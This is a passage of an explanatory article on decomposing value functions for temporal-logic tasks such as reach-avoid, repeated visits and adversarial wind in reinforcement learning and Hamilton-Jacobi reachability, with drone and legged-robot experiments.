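- **OR**: the value is the larger of the two parts' values.
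- **Until**: in "stay safe until the rest of the task begins", the rest of the task can be replaced by its value.
- **Next**: a task that starts on the next step can be replaced by its value there.
- **AND**: one part can be replaced by its value if the agent's actions can't affect the other part, for example because it only describes the current state.

A general AND has to be rewritten before these rules apply. "Visit A and B" becomes "reach A while B is still possible, or reach B while A is still possible". Repeating this for N targets gives one reach-avoid function for each non-empty set of targets the agent hasn't visited yet, or 2^N − 1 in total. Five targets need 31 functions and ten need 1,023. If the order is fixed, the number of functions grows only in proportion to N.

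The paper also covers tasks that the agent must repeat forever, such as visiting two delivery sites again and again. The value of visiting each site depends on being able to visit the other afterwards, so the value functions depend on each other in a loop. Ordinary reach-avoid updates might not converge in this case. Sharpless and colleagues therefore introduce a new Bellman equation and prove that it has a unique solution, which approaches the correct values as the discount factor approaches 1.

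Their algorithm trains one network for all the values and another for all the policies. They compared it with four other methods on simulated tasks, using three training runs and 256 starting positions. When the order was fixed, it reliably visited up to 128 targets while avoiding buildings. When it could visit them in any order, its success fell as they added targets, but it still did better than the other methods. It also had the highest success rate in simulations of herding, delivery and a robot arm moving objects.

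Two of the tasks were then tested on real robots. In one, a drone and a four-legged robot herded three other drones through a narrow gap to a target. The herding drone flew through the gap to collect the herd while the slower four-legged robot waited on the other side. In the other, two drones kept visiting delivery sites and returning to the four-legged robot for supplies. The four-legged robot had to stay in an area where the drones weren't allowed to fly, so they had to meet at the edge of that area. These runs show that the learned policies can work outside a simulator, but the simulations are better evidence of how often they succeed.

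The method only looks for a path with the highest possible score. It doesn't minimise time or energy, so a slow path can score as high as a fast one.

### Why correct values may not be enough to act on

When delay doesn't lower the value, an agent can fail to ever finish its task. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (Sharpless et al., 2026) gives an example with two states, 0 and 1. The agent can choose either one as its next state, and its task is to reach state 1 eventually. In state 0, moving to state 1 has a value of 1, but so does staying, because the agent can still move later. An agent that picks any action with the highest value could therefore stay in state 0 forever. The step penalties in the junction example prevent this because every delay reduces the value.

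The method of So and colleagues solves the problem with a timer. The agent works out the shortest time in which it can achieve the best possible score, then chooses actions that meet that deadline. They prove this is optimal for a broad class of temporal-logic tasks, including chains of "until", safety rules that always apply, and repeated visits. The proof requires deterministic dynamics and a finite number of possible scores. The agent also needs the history of states, as well as its current state, to choose an action.

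They also use the values to correct another policy's actions on a real drone. A filter that only prevented collisions kept the drone safe but let it fail its task. The full filter blocked any action that would leave the drone unable to complete the task.

### Wind and other opponents

Random outcomes break these exact splits too, and Sharpless and colleagues note that the equalities in their proofs then become inequalities.

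Taking the maximum of two tasks' values can fail even for OR when an opponent works against the agent. The 2026 paper *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* gives the example of a drone in strong wind that can guarantee it will either reach its target safely or stay safe forever. The drone can't guarantee either outcome separately, because the wind determines which one happens. Both separate values are therefore negative, and so is their maximum, although the value of the OR task is positive.

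Some value functions can still be split exactly when there is an opponent. *Exact Decomposition of Value Functions for Two-Player Games in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) proves this for reaching two targets in a fixed order, provided the safety constraints don't become stricter after the first target.
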